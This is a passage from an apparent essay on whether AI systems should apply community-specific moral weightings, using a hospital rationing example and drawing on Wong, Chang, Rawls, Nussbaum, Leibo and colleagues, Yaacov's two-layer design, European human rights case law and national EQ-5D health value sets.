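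Wong derives constraints from this function and from human nature. Any adequate morality must include reciprocity, a norm of returning good for good, because self-interest would otherwise strain people's willingness to cooperate. It must be justifiable to the governed, which means nobody may use a falsehood, such as the claim that a race is naturally inferior, to defend subordinating a group. It must also include what he calls accommodation, a willingness to maintain constructive relationships with people despite serious disagreement.

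Wong's theory is close to metric pluralism because he thinks the moralities that pass these tests often share the same values but rank them differently. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) contrasts traditions that highly value relationship and community with traditions that highly value personal autonomy and rights. But he told Marshall that an ethic centred on community can also protect an individual's interests, though it will try to reconcile them with other people's. Both traditions would give autonomy some weight in the hospital's profile but disagree about how much.

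Profiles 1 and 2 could probably both satisfy Wong's constraints. A hospital would fail the justifiability test if it gave an ethnic group low priority because its managers falsely believed that the group felt less pain. An auditor could not always detect this from the profile alone, because the test concerns the reasons behind the weights, and two hospitals could choose the same weights for different reasons.

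To argue that more than one morality is true, Wong appeals to moral ambivalence, the experience of disagreeing with someone but finding their position reasonable enough to make you less confident in your own. A reviewer of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this experience is common, because many people will grant that an opponent is reasonable without doubting that they themselves are right. The reviewer thinks Wong's better argument is that facts about human nature rule out some moralities without singling one out. But a universalist could accept that too, and say that the one true morality permits either of two policies in some circumstances. Who is right makes little practical difference for the hospitals, since they may act differently whether there are two true moralities or one that permits both policies.

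According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks the group should choose among the adequate moralities because morality could not support cooperation if each individual set their own priorities. This reasoning makes sense for rationing, where a hospital needs one policy for all its patients. It gives much less support to a local profile in a chatbot that advises someone on a private decision, because nobody else has to coordinate with the answer.

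Wong also does not think that belonging to a group is enough to subject a person to its norms, so his theory does not support a system that looks up a patient's ethnicity and applies the matching weights. The reviewer gives the example of a few Confucian families in the United States, who belong both to an individualistic society and to a Confucian tradition with different priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no objective way to divide the world into the groups to which moral truth is relative, and that choosing the relevant group is itself a moral question.

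### Tolerance as a universal value

Critics object that this view undermines itself. If all moral standards are local, then the rule against imposing your standards on others is local too, and a society without that rule does nothing wrong by imposing its own. A relativist who makes an exception for tolerance accepts that at least one value is universal.

The objection refutes any argument that infers a duty of tolerance from relativism alone. Ressler (2008), in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, describes how the philosopher Geoffrey Harrison diagnosed the mistake. Relativists tend to say that one moral system is "as good as" another. If they mean this morally, they are using a moral system and no longer just observing moral systems from outside. If they mean only that both systems are, say, equally consistent, nothing follows about how to treat anybody.

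Wong has tried two ways around this. In 1984 he added a premise, derived from Kant, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Relativism then matters, because people whose basic values differ from ours may have no reason to accept our justification. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument is relevant only to people who accept the premise. In his later work Wong relies on accommodation, which he says any adequate morality must include. This is consistent only because it draws on the part of his theory that is not relativist. Accommodation also requires more than leaving people alone, since it includes learning from them and compromising with them where possible.

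Velleman recommends humility instead. Outsiders cannot assume that the Kikuyu have reason to change their ways, but they can talk with the Kikuyu and hope to find such reasons within that way of life. This is mostly advice about what to believe, so a developer could follow it and still refuse to build a system that carries out the practice.

A metric pluralist can therefore answer the objection by admitting that communities may not set their own weight for at least one value. If the principle of accommodation entitles a community to have others respect its weights, the community cannot use that same principle to defend giving no weight to accommodating its neighbours.

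### Incommensurability

People can also believe in objective values and doubt that those values determine a weighting. Isaiah Berlin held such a view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that some values are universal, but that many objective values, such as justice and mercy or liberty and equality, conflict and have no common measure. He called this pluralism and rejected the label "relativism". Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* raises a similar doubt about whether there is an objective answer to who should get scarce health resources, the worst off or those who would benefit most.

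Joseph Raz's small-improvement test, from his example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, also applies to the hospital's policies. If neither A nor B seems better, the additive formula can represent this only as a tie, at a benefit weight of 0.5625. Even a tiny increase in A's benefit score would break the tie, so if A and B still seem impossible to rank after such an increase, no single set of weights captures the comparison.

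A range of weights can represent two policies as on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which one option is better than another if it is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose, for illustration, that any benefit weight from 0.5 to 0.65 is permissible, with autonomy at 0.1 and equity making up the rest. B leads A by 0.05 at a benefit weight of 0.5, and A leads B by 0.07 at 0.65, so either preference is permissible and the policies are on a par. If A's benefit score rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the improved policy beats the original A at every permissible weight but still trails B by 0.025 at 0.5. As in Raz's example, the small improvement doesn't make A better than B.

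If values work like this, two communities at opposite ends of the range can adopt different policies without either being mistaken. But a community that used Profile 2 would be making an error, because its benefit weight of 0.4 would fall outside the range. A policy that scored lower than A on all three values would rank below A at every weight, so no community could have good reason to pick it over A.

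Ruth Chang makes a similar point without numbers by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. But if we imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little less creative than the last, we eventually reach one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Two values can lack a precise exchange rate and still allow many confident comparisons. Even if health and equity are incommensurable, that would not justify a hospital in giving up most of its patients' health for a tiny gain in equity.

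The argument also assumes that reason leaves the choice open. Some philosophers think seemingly incommensurable options are comparable, but we don't know enough to compare them. If they are right, there is a correct weighting that nobody has identified, and the universalist's argument from uncertainty applies. John Broome holds instead that the comparison is vague. If so, further research might not produce an answer, and somebody would still have to choose.

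Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that the central cases of hard choice arise because the options are on a par, not because people are ignorant or the options are incomparable. She thinks people can respond to such a choice by committing to an option. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports her example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend their life with, but if they merely drift into the relationship, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

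If communities can commit to a weighting as individuals do, this would explain how one of several permissible weightings could become the right one for a particular community. It would also cast doubt on profiles that companies infer from past behaviour, since a hospital's records, for example, may show only practices that it adopted without committing to them.

Chang herself draws a different conclusion and wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ranking options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that rely on multi-objective optimisation, a standard way of pursuing several goals at once, are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. The additive formula illustrates the difficulty,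 because its totals always produce a ranking or an exact tie. A system could instead try every permissible weighting and alert a person when the results conflict, as they do for A and B, but someone would first have to decide which weightings are permissible.

A stored local profile therefore fits awkwardly with Chang's view. A community that has debated benefit and equity and settled on a weighting has perhaps made a commitment. But the system will apply that weighting to cases nobody in the debate imagined, and some of those may be hard choices the community has not yet faced.

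### From no correct weighting to a right to choose

Suppose that benefit weights of 0.5 and 0.65 are equally defensible. A community that chooses 0.5 then makes no mistake, but neither would the developer, a health ministry or someone tossing a coin, so this does not show that the choice belongs to the community. A universalist could accept everything Raz and Chang say about hard choices and still apply one permissible weighting to the whole world. Doing so would treat like cases alike, which is a reason to have only one weighting if nothing else favours one permissible weighting over another.

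An example from Harrison, which Ressler discusses, shows why the missing step matters. A doctor must decide whether to give a child a blood transfusion that the parents oppose on religious grounds. Harrison argues that the question of who should decide is part of the question of what the doctor should do, so the doctor cannot answer it before taking a moral position. A doctor who defers to the parents has made a moral decision, and the child may die as a result. Likewise, a developer who loads a community's profile has decided that the community's wishes matter more than anything the developer could achieve by overriding them. The developer needs a reason for that decision, and the absence of a uniquely correct weighting does not provide one.

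Raz's example makes the step from individual to community choice look easier than it is, because the person choosing between law and music will live with the result. Most people who vote on a rationing policy will never be denied care under it. The argument from incommensurability therefore needs a further premise about who has authority over a shared decision.

### Self-government

One source of that authority is the idea that people may decide the rules they live under, even when they decide imperfectly. Applied to the hospital, the argument goes:

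1. People who live under a shared rule and pay for the institution that applies it have a claim to decide what the rule is.
2. They do not lose this claim just because someone else would decide better.
3. The hospital's trade-off between benefit and equity is such a rule.

A developer should therefore not replace the community's weighting with a better one against its will.

This argument doesn't depend on relativism or incommensurability. Suppose the correct benefit weight is exactly 0.6 and a community has voted for 0.4. The community has made a mistake, but it may still be entitled to policy B. Self-government can therefore justify following weightings that the argument from incommensurability would rule out. It also offers a reply to the universalist objection that an AI system should not act on a moral mistake just because people around it share it. We don't usually think a civil servant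 does wrong by carrying out a lawful policy that she voted against. She should refuse to carry out some policies, but those are much worse than a slightly misjudged trade-off.

A vote does not make a weighting morally correct. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers amending Wong's theory so that a group's choices count as correct only if everyone could join the discussion and the majority ruled, but finds this inadequate. The fact that a procedure produced a value is not ordinarily people's reason for holding it. Someone who loses a vote on rationing will still believe the majority was wrong. This is a good objection to a theory of moral truth, but it is compatible with the argument from self-government, because the losing voter can consistently regard the result as both mistaken and binding.

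The claim to self-government covers only decisions about people's own affairs. Parents who refuse a transfusion for their child are deciding for someone else, so they need a different justification. A town's vote on how to run its hospital gives it no authority over the hospital in the next town.

People must also have had a real say in the weighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a few members of a society hold great power over the rest, the weaker members may be prudent to accept an agreement that has no moral authority. The same goes for a weighting that the powerful impose on everyone else. A majority that used its weighting to take away a minority's say would undermine its own claim to set the weights, since that claim depends on people having a say.

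This argument gives little support to building local profiles by surveying a population and using the average answer. Even if the survey is accurate, the respondents have not made a rule. They may not know that a company is using their answers, and they cannot repeal the result. If a town council studied the developer's default weighting and voted to adopt it, the argument would support using the default there, even if a survey showed that residents had different priorities.

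Defenders of self-government think people everywhere have a right to a say, which is a universal moral claim. This does not contradict their position, because they never held that all moral standards are local.

### Conflict management

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, try to make the case without relying on either moral truth or a right to self-government. They work mostly at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They propose to drop what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics, and see what kind of AI safety results. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can drop to get a different but consistent geometry.

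They also doubt the axiom. Many disagreements, they say, persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some people believe fairness means equal shares, while others believe it means giving people what they need, rewarding effort or upholding an established hierarchy. Societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people manage conflicts they cannot resolve. The researchers would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

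Leibo and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the thinking they reject. This is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky did not expect everyone to agree. But his proposal does put an idealised version of people's wishes ahead of what people now say they want, and Leibo and colleagues object to that as well.

Their alternative, the appropriateness framework, has four principles:

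- Contextual grounding means giving the system information about its situation, such as the region, the roles of the people involved, local practices and even the time of day.
- Community customization means letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, "while respecting broader societal constraints".
- Continual adaptation means that the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change, instead of relying on a training process that has ended.
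- Polycentric governance means dividing decisions among overlapping authorities, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with defined responsibilities.

The principle of community customization amounts to metric pluralism when the norms are about how to trade values off against each other. The other principles concern how a system would learn local norms, keep up with them and answer to people outside the community. The researchers acknowledge that contextual grounding could require a lot of personal information, and say it must come with strong privacy protections.

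Leibo and colleagues argue that a uniform system becomes bland. When a model receives only the text of a request, without information about whether the user is in a quiet library or a lively casino, its designers choose behaviour that would be acceptable in the least forgiving setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support assistant. They argue that a single system used everywhere would do worse in each setting than a specialised system with the same abilities.

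Blandness is a good reason to tell a system where it is being used, but a weaker reason to give it local weights. A universalist can endorse a single rule that allows riskier jokes in comedy writing than in technical support. Blandness supports metric pluralism only if communities want different behaviour even after the system knows everything relevant about the situation. Communities sometimes do, but comparing comedy with technical support does not show this.

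The researchers' other argument, which bears more directly on weights, is that uniform systems will "spark resistance, erode trust, and destabilize our institutions". They add that this instability could hinder the careful cooperation needed to manage advanced AI. People may well reject software that rations their treatment according to a foreign company's priorities, even if those priorities are correct. But Leibo and colleagues present this as a worry and do not measure how people react to uniform systems. Local profiles could cause resentment too, for example among patients who discover that a hospital an hour away would have treated them. The argument therefore supports whichever weighting, local or uniform, would cause less conflict in a given case.

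### What justifies the remaining constraints

Leibo and colleagues would limit what communities can customise. The company that provides the base model would keep "fundamental safety guardrails" in place while others adapted it. Leibo and colleagues also deny that "anything goes", and mention the widespread condemnation of war crimes. They regard such limits as principles that particular political systems, such as liberal democracies, defend pragmatically to protect pluralism and prevent coexistence from breaking down, rather than as timeless truths.

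On the researchers' premises, preventing breakdown justifies some constraints. A system should not help one community attack another, or help any group or AI company gain overwhelming power, which the researchers consider a fundamental risk. But this justification does little to protect people too weak to threaten anyone. The researchers observe that a social order can remain stable through coercion or inertia while many people privately reject it. If a hospital put a small, unpopular minority at the back of every queue, it might cause no conflict.

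Supporters of community-set weights could reply that they want people to flourish together, which they describe as more than a stable peace. But they would then have to say whose vision of a flourishing future will serve as the model. They ask the same question of people who want to prevent human extinction, and it is just as hard for the supporters themselves to answer.

It is also unclear how the provider would know which guardrails are fundamental. Leibo and colleagues argue that people cannot easily distinguish rules critical for cooperation from "silly" rules that their society happens to enforce, and cannot tell from within their own culture which of their principles other cultures might accept. If they are right, the provider's engineers may mistake one of their own customs for a safety requirement. Polycentric governance would help by letting regulators and others challenge the engineers'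 choices. But if the constraints get their authority from liberal-democratic institutions, it is hard to see what justifies applying them in a country that has different institutions and rejects the constraints.

Velleman's distinction between universal and ubiquitous norms offers one solution. A constraint might hold in every community for that community's own reasons, without being true independently of any community. Researchers could look for such constraints empirically, which would suit Leibo and colleagues, who want to study moral convergence instead of assuming it. But they would find only constraints that every community already has reason to accept, and these might not help the minority at the back of the queue.

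Wong's requirement of justifiability to the governed would protect that minority if the hospital used a falsehood to justify giving it low priority. To use this requirement, the researchers would have to accept his claim that some moralities fail to serve morality's purpose, even if the societies that live by them are peaceful. They could instead say that they care about protecting the weak, and defend that commitment without claiming to prove it. That would fit their pragmatism, but it would impose one of their own values on communities that weigh it differently.

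## The case for local weights above a shared floor

If communities could set their weights without limit, one could give an unpopular minority the lowest priority in every decision. The middle position rules this out with a shared floor and lets communities choose their own weights among the remaining options.

The middle position relies on people being surer of some moral judgements than of others. Most people are far more confident that a hospital must not turn patients away because of their religion than that it should give benefit a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4. A developer can act on the first judgement everywhere without claiming to know the right weight. Universalists may ask why a developer who is sure enough to impose some moral claims on everyone should not work out the rest. Perhaps one day it should, but the middle position requires only that nobody has yet answered the remaining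 questions well enough to justify overriding the people who live with the result.

### Walzer, Rawls and Nussbaum

In *Thick and Thin* (2019, first published in 1994), the political philosopher Michael Walzer separates two kinds of moral argument. Members of a society use thick arguments with each other, drawing on their own history and culture. Thin arguments make sense across cultures. Walzer recalls seeing people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once and could have joined the march, though he did not share the marchers' history.

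According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, the areas of agreement include objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor, while the central questions of distributive justice belong to thick morality. Rationing a treatment is a question of distributive justice, so Walzer's minimum would leave the choice between policies A and B to each community. Walzer thinks of the minimum as something people find by noticing what their thick moralities have in common, rather than a foundation that societies build on. It is therefore close to what Velleman calls ubiquitous norms, and offers little to the victims of a practice that their own society's morality fully accepts.

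John Rawls gave a reason for leaving the weights open. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributed disagreement among people who reason carefully and in good faith to what he called the burdens of judgement. He noted that evidence is often complex, that concepts are often vague, and that people who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, partly because they have had different experiences. Rawls concluded that citizens should not use state power to impose a whole moral outlook that others can reasonably reject. He was writing about the citizens of a single democracy. A developer that sets the weights for hospitals abroad seems to need an even better justification, because the patients there cannot vote it out.

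In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves high office for Muslims but tolerates other religions and consults every group before the government decides. He called such a society decent if it does not attack its neighbours, secures basic human rights and follows an idea of the common good that its judges and officials sincerely accept. The rights include security and the means to live, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment of similar cases, but not an equal vote. Rawls thought liberal societies should accept a decent people as an equal and not press it to become liberal.

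Martha Nussbaum thinks Rawls's floor is too low. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she objected that he puts respect for peoples ahead of respect for the individuals within them, who may never have agreed to their society's doctrine. Her own floor is a list of ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, including living a life of normal length, having good health, being safe from assault and planning one's own life. A just society brings each person up to a threshold on all ten, and plenty of one capability does not make up for too little of another. Communities may spell out the capabilities in their own ways and set the exact thresholds somewhat differently. They must also leave people free not to use a capability, so someone who fasts when food is available has not fallen below the floor.

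These three floors would probably treat policy C differently. C does the most for health but scores only 0.1 on autonomy. Walzer's minimum might permit it, since ignoring patients' wishes about a treatment usually falls well short of tyranny. Rawls's decent society could adopt it after consulting the groups affected. Nussbaum would have good reason to reject it, because it leaves patients little control over their own bodies and plans. She would also want to know whether anyone gets no care, which the hospital's scores do not show. The equity score measures how evenly the chance of treatment is spread across groups, so a policy could score 0.9 and still leave a few people without care.

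### Yaacov's two-layer design

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, turns the middle position into a design for an AI system. It is a conceptual blueprint, without a working version, for a system that would reason entirely through language models. The developers would build a universal layer first and a local layer second:

1. They train the model on philosophical writing about ethics, leaving out work that accepts relativism.
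2. They train it on cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. Partiality towards compatriots is a legitimate value, for example, but people can use it to excuse discrimination. Maximising utility might justify killing one person to give that person's organs to five others.
3. The model learns to recognise the same pattern in cases it has not seen.
4. A community adds material of its own, such as religious texts or professional codes, and ranks its priorities. The model rejects anything that conflicts with the universal layer.
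5. The model studies moral choices within the community and infers how people there weigh different considerations.

The first three steps produce what Yaacov calls a moral threshold. It determines which arguments may count, rather than which actions are permitted, and the system applies it when learning from a community, deliberating, or receiving input from outsiders. A country may tell the system to reward merit at the expense of equality, because both values are above the threshold, but it may not tell the system to discriminate against a religious minority.

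When a conflict arises, the system first looks for a way to remove it. If one patient wants a breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse can put a quiet fan beside the first patient and leave the window shut. The system also looks for compromises and ways to compensate whoever loses. It weighs the remaining reasons against each other only if these steps fail. Because this takes time, the system would also train a faster model to imitate its conclusions in emergencies.

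Screening arguments has an advantage over inspecting a finished profile, because it could catch a hospital manager who gives an ethnic group low priority based on the false claim that its members feel less pain. But the manager could then offer a different reason, such as that its members miss more appointments and so gain less from treatment. This reason appeals to benefit, a legitimate value, and might be true. The third step should help the system spot such cases, but the system would have to distinguish a pretext from an honest argument made in the same words.

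One of Yaacov's examples, privacy versus security, supports local weighting less than it seems to. People in low-crime societies may put privacy above security, while people in high-crime areas accept less privacy in return for safety. A universalist can accept this too, because the circumstances differ. Merit and equality make a better example, since two countries in the same circumstances could still disagree about how to weigh them.

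The content of the threshold depends on which books go into the first step, a choice Yaacov leaves for later work. Leaving out relativists would exclude Velleman and probably Wong, although Wong's theory rules out many of the practices that Yaacov wants to exclude. Yaacov has also argued that the threshold must rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though deontology, a major ethical theory, can support the refusal. Most people would probably agree with him, but a community of strict pacifists would not, and the threshold would exclude one of its deepest convictions along with racial discrimination.

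### What a floor can settle

A floor can easily decide the question that its supporters wanted to leave to communities. The hospital example, with the scores and profiles as before, shows how:

| Floor | Policies left | Choice under Profile 1 | Choice under Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | C | B |
| Autonomy at least 0.3 | A, B | A | B |
| Equity at least 0.5 | B, C | C | B |
| Autonomy at least 0.3 and equity at least 0.5 | B | B | B |
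| Autonomy at least 0.65 | None | None | None |

With only the autonomy floor of 0.3, the two communities choose different policies. If the developer adds an equity floor of 0.5, that rules out policy A, which scores 0.4 on equity, and both communities get B. Their different profiles no longer affect the result. The first community would reasonably complain that the developer has sided with the second and presented that choice as a minimum standard.

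On its own, the equity floor removes A but keeps C, which meets it with a score of exactly 0.5, so the first community ends up with the policy that does worst on autonomy. A floor under one value can therefore push a community towards sacrificing another that has no floor.

Anyone who cares about the choice between A and B now has a reason to argue over where the floor is set. The first community will want the equity minimum at 0.4 or lower, and the second will be happy with anything higher. To keep the floor separate from that dispute, the developer could ask whether the case for a constraint depends on one side's weighting. "Equity must reach 0.5 because equity matters more than the first community thinks" depends on such a weighting, but someone who cares mainly about benefit can accept "No patient may lose a place in the queue because of ethnicity." The test will not settle every case.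 Nussbaum's thresholds, for example, rest on a view of what a decent life requires, and a community might reject that view for the same reasons that led it to its weights.

It also matters who sets the floor. A company has some standing to do so because it is responsible for what its products do. OpenAI, for instance, keeps certain rules fixed in local versions of its models. A company can refuse to build a system for persecuting a minority without claiming authority over the country that asked for it, just as a doctor can refuse to assist at a torture session without claiming authority over the police. But this justifies only the company's refusal to take part, and gives it little right to decide how much equity a foreign hospital must achieve. And if only a few companies can supply the system and all of them refuse, the effect is much the same as that of a law nobody voted for.

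If the autonomy floor is 0.65, no policy passes, because even A and B score only 0.6. The hospital cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, since withholding the treatment from everyone is also a policy. Nussbaum calls such situations tragic. If a society cannot bring everyone up to the threshold, whatever it does wrongs somebody, and it should work to change the conditions that forced the choice. In the meantime, the hospital could consider only the policies that come closest to the floor. A and B each miss it by 0.05 and C misses it by 0.55, so the hospital would rule out C and again use the local weights to choose between A and B. Yaacov, following the philosopher Daniel Statman, adds that the losing claim keeps some force and may require an apology or compensation.

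### Prohibitions, minimum scores and permitted ranges

An absolute prohibition rules out an act or a reason no matter what anyone would gain from it. It needs no scale of measurement, and a hospital can usually obey many prohibitions at once because they only require it to refrain from acting. It also does not restrict most trade-offs. But a hospital can respect every prohibition and still let care for rural patients decline year after year. Absolute rules can also have very bad results in rare cases, as in Yaacov's example of the million.

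A minimum score protects against neglect because it concerns what people actually get, but it still has the scaling problem. If analysts adopt the stricter equity scale that halves every score, B falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and a floor of 0.5 rules out all three policies though nothing has changed for patients. The developer would do better to state the minimum as a condition that people can recognise, such as a maximum waiting time for emergency surgery. Even then, a poor region may have no policy that meets a minimum a rich region meets easily.

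A permitted range limits the weights themselves. For example, the developer might require every community to give autonomy a weight of at least 0.1. An auditor can check this by reading the profile, and a hospital always has an option because some policy always has the highest total. But a range doesn't guarantee that the selected policy protects autonomy. Both profiles give autonomy a weight of exactly 0.1, and without a minimum score the first still selects C. If the first community keeps benefit at twice the weight of equity, it must raise the weight of autonomy above about 0.17 before A beats C. For A to beat a policy with perfect scores on benefit and equity but a score of 0.1 on autonomy, that weight would have to be about 0.35. A range strict enough to protect patients' choices reliably would leave communities much less freedom than it was meant to give them.

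Ranges can also settle disputes by accident. With autonomy weighted at 0.1 and no minimum scores, a rule that kept the benefit weight below 0.5125 would select B for every community, because C overtakes B only above that weight.

A developer can combine prohibitions, minimum scores and ranges. Prohibitions suit acts that people condemn in any circumstances, and minimum scores suit basic needs that officials can measure in the same way everywhere. Ranges seem most useful as a check on profiles set carelessly or in bad faith. All of this assumes that the system does what its floor requires, and getting a language model to do so is a separate technical problem.

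### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights has combined shared standards with local variation for half a century. Its *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976) concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. In 1971 the police seized more than 1,200 copies of the English edition. An English court convicted its publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws, fined him £50 and ordered the books destroyed. Yet the book circulated freely in most of the Council of Europe's member states, and the authorities in Scotland had obtained no conviction. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict free expression only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Handyside's supporters argued that if most of Europe could manage without a ban, so could England.

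The Court ruled against him by 13 votes to 1. The judges found no uniform European conception of morals, and held that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are generally better placed than international judges to say what morals require. States therefore have a margin of appreciation, a degree of freedom to decide how to apply a right. The judges added that this freedom "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", in which the Court checks whether a state had a legitimate aim, whether its reasons were relevant and sufficient, and whether the restriction was proportionate. They also stressed that free expression covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb.

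This floor is mostly a test of reasons and proportion, so it resembles Yaacov's threshold more than a minimum score. For some rights the Court uses a prohibition instead. No state has any margin to decide that torture is acceptable, even to prevent terrorism.

The margin varies with the subject. States have little room to restrict political speech and more room to restrict speech that offends moral or religious convictions. The margin also tends to narrow as European countries come to agree. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the government defended Northern Ireland's criminal law against sex between men by pointing to the strength of local moral feeling. The Court accepted that the feeling was genuine but found a violation of the right to private life. It noted that most member states no longer thought such laws necessary and that the authorities had not recently enforced this one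 against consenting adults. The shared floor rose in Northern Ireland partly because opinion had changed elsewhere in Europe, even though the local majority still held its view.

In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights gave Ireland broad discretion over its abortion law, even though it found that a substantial majority of member states allowed abortion on wider grounds. It did so because the moral question was so sensitive and the Irish people held profound views on it. The third applicant, who had cancer and feared that pregnancy endangered her life, still won her case because Ireland gave her no accessible way to find out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion. So even with broad discretion over the substance of its law, Ireland had to let people find out how the law applied to them.

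A floor based on consensus rises only after many countries have already changed, which is a drawback for reformers. It also depends on how many states agree, not how many people. Other human rights bodies have been divided about the margin of appreciation doctrine. According to *Application of the margin of appreciation doctrine in freedom of expression*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has used it expressly and the United Nations Human Rights Committee has used it implicitly. But in its General Comment No. 34 (2011), the Committee refused to let such a margin determine the scope of free expression.

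The Court's record is good evidence that an institution can enforce common standards without making every country strike the same balance. AI developers lack its authority, though, which comes from a treaty in which European states agreed to accept its rulings. The Court defers to national authorities because they know their countries and have to give reasons for what they do. A foreign company that writes a local profile has neither qualification, so the most it can do is defer to local institutions that have both. Case-by-case review would also be too slow. Handyside waited more than five years for a judgment on one book, whereas a hospital system might make thousands of decisions in a day. Reviewers would have to examine the system's general policy and a sample of its decisions, and give patients a quick way to challenge the rest.

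### National weights for health

Health economists already use different numerical weights for different countries. Their most common tool is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients rate each at one of five levels of severity, which gives 3,125 possible health states. A country's value set gives each state a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for states as bad as being dead and negative numbers for worse states. Multiplying that number by the years a patient spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which public agencies use to judge whether a treatment is worth its price.

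The numbers come mainly from time trade-off interviews with members of the public. The interviewer asks someone to compare living for 10 years in a certain health state with living for fewer years in full health, and varies the number of healthy years until the person finds the two equally good. If 10 years in the state are as good as 7 healthy years, the state is worth 0.7.

For states that seem worse than death, the interviewer adds 10 healthy years before the 10 bad ones. Someone who thinks this 20-year life is as good as 4 healthy years gives the bad state a value of (4 − 10) / 10, or −0.6. Each person values only a few states. Researchers often also ask people which of two states is better, and then fit a model that subtracts a certain amount for each level of difficulty on each dimension.

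The values can differ greatly between countries. Being unable to walk about, with no other problem, has a value of 0.776 in Germany and 0.387 in Indonesia. Extreme pain or discomfort alone has a value of 0.388 in Germany and 0.754 in Indonesia. If a hospital could completely cure only one of two such patients for a year, German weights would favour the patient in pain, while Indonesian weights would favour the patient who cannot walk.

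Both studies followed the same version of a standard protocol, but differences in translation, sampling or local circumstances could explain part of the gap. Losing the ability to walk may be worse for a person where streets, homes and workplaces are hard to use in a wheelchair. Respondents presumably imagine the illness in the country where they live, so their answers mix what they value with what the illness would do to them there. A universalist could therefore accept both value sets as local facts to use in a single weighting.

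Supporters of national weights also appeal to legitimacy. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* argues that using Norwegian values makes economic evaluation in Norway more legitimate than borrowing values based on a British survey from three decades earlier. PECUNIA's *Pan-European and Supra-National EQ-5D value sets* describes a more uniform alternative, in which researchers combined existing national sets, partly to provide weights for countries that have none of their own.

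Local weights cause problems when a decision covers more than one country. Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026), in *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, rescored the patients in two international trials with the value sets of the participating countries. In a trial of exercise for patients with advanced breast cancer, the average score for the same answers ranged from 0.762 with Dutch weights to 0.889 with Polish weights. Dutch patients had the second-highest average of six countries when the researchers used German weights for everyone, and the lowest when each country used its own. The choice of value set also changed the estimated probability that a treatment was cost-effective by up to 8.3 percentage points in this trial and 11.1 in the other, a trial of kidney dialysis. In both trials, the new treatment produced more QALYs on average whichever weights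 the researchers used. No guideline specifies which value set to use for a trial in several countries, and an AI system serving patients from several communities would need a rule for this.

National weights also go out of date and are difficult to measure again. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, long relied on interviews from the early 1990s. It declined to adopt an English value set published in 2018 after reviewers questioned some of the interviews and the modelling. Since 27 August 2026 it has used a set based on 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, found that the last two sets gave the English population almost the same average score, 0.885 and 0.891. But the worst possible health state is worth −0.285 in the 2018 set and −0.567 in the new one. The two sets differ in population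 and method as well as date, and no outside standard shows which figure is closer to the truth.

Changing the weights affects who gets treated. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (2026) applied the new weights to treatments that NICE had assessed between 2016 and 2024. On average, estimated QALYs rose by 12.5% for life-extending cancer treatments and fell by 37.5% for non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending it. Patients who need the second kind of treatment could lose access to a drug that works as well as it did before. NICE proposed the change after independent experts had checked the data, and it gave its reasons and invited public comment. A company that changes how its model weighs values in a routine update should do at least as much.

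The precedent covers only some of what an AI system would have to weigh. A person in a time trade-off interview gives up imagined years of their own life to avoid being ill. Nobody else loses anything, so the answers do not show how much total health the person would give up for a fairer distribution, or when a doctor may override a patient's wishes.

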